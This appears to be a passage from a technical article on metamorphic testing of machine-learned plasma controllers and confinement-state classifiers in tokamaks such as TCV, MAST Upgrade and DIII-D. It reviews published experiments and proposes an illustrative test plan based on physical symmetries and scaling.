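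The original rampdown ended in disruptions at about 80 kA of current and 4 kJ of stored energy. The goal was to reach 40 kA and 0.5 kJ before any disruption. Of nine shots with planned rampdowns, two were used to fix an old software problem. In another, the plasma moved vertically out of control. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. The researchers added such errors to the training, and the last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Two of these started at 170 kA instead of 140 kA, a regime with no earlier rampdown data.

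The improvement in stored energy was statistically significant. The improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging shots were excluded (p = 0.024, versus 0.12 with them). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts, for instance with the condition of its walls.

Metamorphic tests can't make up for having so few shots. If a tester generated thousands of follow-ups from five independent shots and found no violations, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such shots would produce a violation.

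### Learned shape control on MAST Upgrade

Each coil in a tokamak affects the whole shape of the plasma. To move one part of the boundary without moving the rest, controllers use virtual circuits, which are combinations of coil-current changes. If P is a list of shape measurements and I a list of coil currents, then

S = ∂P/∂I and δI = S⁺ δP,

where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S. The columns of S⁺ are the virtual circuits. They are accurate only near the plasma for which they were calculated, and a conventional solver needs at least several seconds to calculate them. Engineers therefore usually prepare a few sets before each shot.

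In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the plasma's shape in MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak. Differentiating the predictions gives S within milliseconds. The networks are only one part of the control system, which still uses the ordinary feedback controller.

The researchers requested 5 mm shifts in 5,000 simulated plasmas and checked the results with the conventional solver. Errors were typically 1% to 5% for the main body of the plasma, but reached about 15% for the strike point, where the plasma's exhaust hits the wall. The solver's virtual circuits also could not easily move the exhaust region independently, so part of the difficulty comes from the coils.

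In a companion paper, Pentland, Ross and colleagues (2026) ran the networks in closed-loop simulations. Control remained accurate to within about a centimetre when the virtual circuits were updated every 20 milliseconds instead of every 2. It also worked despite realistic measurement noise and incorrect assumptions about the plasma's internal profiles, including a case where one of two heating beams had failed.

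These results are good evidence that the whole control system is robust, but weaker evidence that the networks are accurate, because feedback can correct for a fairly inaccurate circuit. In the two scenarios with different update rates, virtual circuits calculated once at the start worked almost as well as updated ones.

Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in a third paper with that title, then tried the networks on the real machine:

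| Shot | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 53996 | Hold a constant shape | Finished as planned |
| 54000 | Make small shape changes and sweep the exhaust outwards | Followed the requests until a protection system stopped the shot |
| 54002 | Stretch the plasma and sweep the exhaust | Completed the change, then lost control of the shape |
| 54168 | Control all seven shape measurements at once | Reached the planned rampdown, with temporary deviations |

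The researchers don't attribute the early stop in shot 54000 to the networks. The loss of control in shot 54002 is more relevant to testing because the earlier simulation did not predict it. The controller had left one shape measurement free, and the researchers suggest that a difference between the modelled and real plasma may have let it drift.

In shot 54168, two shape measurements responded almost identically to the coils at one point. Trying to correct them independently required very large current changes, which may explain one of the deviations. The four shots show that the approach can work on a real tokamak. The researchers did not set out to compare it with conventional control, and the shots do not show that it works better.

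### An illustrative test plan

The following plan is an illustration, not a published experiment. Its first three relations apply to the MAST Upgrade networks, which have 17 inputs: 12 coil currents, the plasma current, and four numbers describing the plasma's internal profiles. The tolerances for these three relations are rough estimates based on the errors Ross and colleagues report.

| Relation | Transformation | Precondition | Output map | Tolerance |
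|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down mirroring | Reverse the current in the one up-down antisymmetric coil circuit | Symmetric coils and walls | None for the inner and outer radius; ignore the other five outputs | 1 mm for the inner radius, 3 mm for the outer |
| Small current changes | Halve a change that moves the plasma by 5 mm | The plasma's boundary keeps the same basic form | Double the resulting shift | 0.25 mm for the main body, 0.75 mm for the strike point |
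| Magnetic equilibrium | Multiply all 17 inputs by 1.05 | Inputs stay within the training range and coil limits | None | 1 to 5 mm, depending on the output |
| Scaling between machines | Change size, magnetic field, density and temperature together | Matching shape, walls and impurities; the model receives the machine's size | Convert the outputs back to the original scale | Tens of percent, as a stress test |

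Mirroring the plasma top to bottom reverses the current in the antisymmetric coil circuit. It doesn't change the other circuits, because their currents match above and below the machine's midplane. Five of the networks' seven outputs describe the lower half of the plasma. Their mirror images are in the upper half, which the networks don't predict, so the tester can compare only the inner and outer radius. If the antisymmetric circuit carries no current, the original and mirrored inputs are identical and the test is useless.

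The networks' mean error for the outer radius is 1.35 mm, so a tolerance of 3 mm is a little over twice that. The root-mean-square error is 6.2 mm, much larger than the mean, so some predictions must be far worse than the rest. A mirror test might find some of them.

**Small current changes.** The tester has to apply the linear-response relation, used earlier for whole flights, to the predicted shape. A test on the virtual circuits would always pass, because the controller multiplies each requested shift by a matrix, so halving the request halves the current change.

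**Magnetic equilibrium.** The plasma's shape follows from the Grad–Shafranov equation, which balances its pressure against the magnetic forces:

Δ*ψ = −μ₀R²p′ − FF′

Here ψ is the magnetic flux, Δ* is a linear differential operator, μ₀ is a constant and R is the distance from the machine's central axis. The terms p′ and FF′ describe how the pressure and the magnetic field around the ring vary across the plasma, and four of the networks' inputs set their values. If ψ, p′ and FF′ all increase by 5% at every point, both sides increase by 5% and the equation still holds. The coils' contribution to ψ is proportional to their currents, so the coil currents must also increase by 5%, as must the plasma current.

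The contours of ψ mark the plasma's boundary. Multiplying ψ by 1.05 changes their values but not their positions, so all seven outputs should stay the same. But the virtual circuits should change, because moving the plasma by the same distance now takes 5% more current. This relation uses every input and output, so it is probably the most useful of the four.

The conventional solver can check any of these predictions, so ground truth about the simulated shape isn't scarce. The first three relations are mainly a quick way to screen many inputs before running the solver. None of them can show that the real plasma matches the solver's assumptions.

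**Scaling between machines.** Like the pendulum's motion, much of the physics of a hot plasma depends on a few dimensionless numbers, including the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the collision rate, and the size of the particles' orbits relative to the machine. To keep these fixed in a tokamak twice as large, the density must fall to a quarter, the temperature to about 71% and the magnetic field to about 42%. Events then take about 2.4 times as long.

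This relation doesn't apply to the MAST Upgrade networks because they don't receive the machine's size. It is only approximate for models that do receive it, since walls and impurities don't scale in the same way. *Combining physics-based and data-driven predictions for quantitatively accurate models that extrapolate well* (Abbate, Fable and colleagues, 2024) compares two tokamaks, DIII-D in the United States and ASDEX Upgrade in Germany. DIII-D's carbon wall can release gas faster than the pumps remove it, so its controller often can't lower the density. A scaled command may therefore be impossible to carry out.

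In *Combining physics-based simulations and experimental data from multiple machines*, Abbate, Kolemen and colleagues list dimensionless numbers as one way to learn from several tokamaks at once. However, adding data from ASDEX Upgrade did not significantly improve predictions for DIII-D in the 2024 study.

### Where a mirrored plasma behaves differently

Tokamak plasmas can switch abruptly between low confinement (L-mode) and high confinement (H-mode). *Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks* (De Lucca, Ricci and Labit, 2026) describes how turbulence near the edge suddenly falls when heating exceeds a threshold. The plasma then holds its energy about twice as long.

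The threshold depends on the direction of the ions' slow vertical drift as well as the plasma's shape. It is generally lower when the ions drift towards the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. Reversing the magnetic field around the ring reverses this drift but doesn't affect the Grad–Shafranov equation.

Suppose a tester mirrors a plasma so that its X-point moves from the bottom to the top, but leaves the field around the ring unchanged. The mirrored shape is correct, but the drift now points away from the X-point. *Turbulent Origin of the Edge Radial Electric Field Asymmetry* (2026) reports that the measured thresholds for the two drift directions differ by about a factor of two, and estimates a factor of 1.7 from simulations with the same magnetic equilibrium and heating. The same heating power could therefore put one plasma in H-mode and leave its supposed mirror image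 in L-mode. As with the drone in a breeze, the tester has mirrored only part of the situation, and a complete mirroring would also reverse the field around the ring.

Even a monotone relation can fail, such as the expectation that a denser plasma needs more heating to reach H-mode. De Lucca and colleagues note that the heating threshold first falls and then rises as density increases, and they propose a theory that accounts for both this minimum and the effect of the drift. Practical tools still rely on adjustments. For example, *Kinetic Equilibrium Prediction at TCV using RAPTOR and FBT* (2026) multiplies a standard threshold formula by an ad hoc factor to allow for the plasma's geometry.

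Labels are also uncertain near a transition. In *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods*, Poels, Venturini and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on TCV shots to distinguish L-mode, H-mode and a rapidly alternating state between them. One expert labelled all 302 shots for consistency, so the labels share that expert's biases. Accuracy dropped sharply within about 5 milliseconds of a transition. A tester should therefore leave out these moments or treat them as a stress test, since a tiny change in the input can legitimately change the answer.

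One reasonable relation is that, away from transitions, removing a redundant sensor signal should leave the predicted state unchanged. Poels and colleagues examined missing and broken signals because only about 64% of their shots had every signal. Their classifier combines 52 models with different sets of input signals, so it can still make a prediction when some are missing. *Plasma Confinement State Classification in Fusion Power Plants* (2026) also found that combining two DIII-D classifiers, each using instruments suited to a reactor, was more accurate than either alone.

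### Turbulence and disruptions

Turbulence carries heat and particles out of the plasma, which shapes its temperature and density profiles. Conservation of energy and particles holds, but predicting the profiles also requires knowing how strong the turbulence is. So no exact relation gives a tester the correct profile after a change such as a 20% increase in plasma current.

Abbate and colleagues tested how well neural networks and physics-based simulators handle such changes. In one experiment, they trained networks on 13,572 DIII-D shots with currents below 0.9 MA, then predicted profiles 300 milliseconds ahead in shots between 1.0 and 1.2 MA. The later journal version, *Combining physics-based and data-driven models for quantitatively accurate plasma profile prediction*, reports that both networks extrapolating far beyond their training data and state-of-the-art physics-based predictors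 did worse than assuming that the profiles would not change. Combining the two approaches improved predictions by 5% to 10% over either alone. A metamorphic relation based on one of these simulators would reproduce that simulator's errors.

Disruptions are at least as difficult. Wang and colleagues kept their planned rampdowns below a standard density limit, but note that this limit is approximate and physicists don't fully understand it. Small changes can also have large effects, as the gap error on TCV showed. On JET, a larger tokamak in Britain, raising the plasma current by about 15% increased the share of shots that disrupted from around 20% to 50%. A relation requiring small changes to have small effects would therefore be false for some real plasmas. It could still help stress-test a planned rampdown by showing which small control errors the plan can't tolerate.

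### Interface contracts

If a learned model works only under certain conditions, the control system needs a specification of those conditions. *Robustness by Design*, a 2025 workshop paper by Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev, proposes interface contracts for this purpose. A contract states where each part of a control system applies, when another part must take over, and how to trace every action to the part responsible.

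The paper's example uses a learned classifier to identify the plasma's confinement state. If the classifier's sensor signals degrade or its confidence falls below a set threshold, a physics-based model takes over. The paper contains no experiment and doesn't say how to choose the threshold.

Metamorphic testing could help engineers write such a contract, although Glukhov and colleagues don't suggest this. Engineers could include the preconditions of a valid relation in the contract. They could also exclude a region where violations recur, but passing the tests wouldn't prove that a region is safe.

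The physics-based fallback needs testing too. Glukhov and colleagues say that it remains valid over a broader range than the classifier, but the profile experiments show that physics-based models can also extrapolate badly. Those experiments didn't cover confinement states, so they don't show that this fallback would fail, but engineers can't assume it will work just because it is based on physics.

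### Has anyone run such a test?

There appears to be no published metamorphic test of a plasma controller or a confinement-state classifier. *Robustness by Design* doesn't include one, and two searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found none. These searches are too limited to rule one out, particularly if the researchers used a different name for the method.

The closest published work in plasma physics uses symmetries for training. In *Embedding physical symmetries into machine-learned reduced plasma physics models via data augmentation*, McGrae-Menge, Pierce and colleagues (2025) simulated magnetic reconnection, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin. They then calculated how the same plasma would look to observers moving at different velocities. The laws of physics are the same for these observers, so one computationally intensive simulation provides many training examples.

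Models trained only on the original view sometimes learned false relationships that depended on the observer's velocity. Training on the other views as well suppressed these relationships and made the models more accurate. A tester could use the same transformation to look for such errors in a finished model, without running another simulation. These models describe plasma behavior but don't control it, so the results don't show how often a learned plasma controller would violate a relation.
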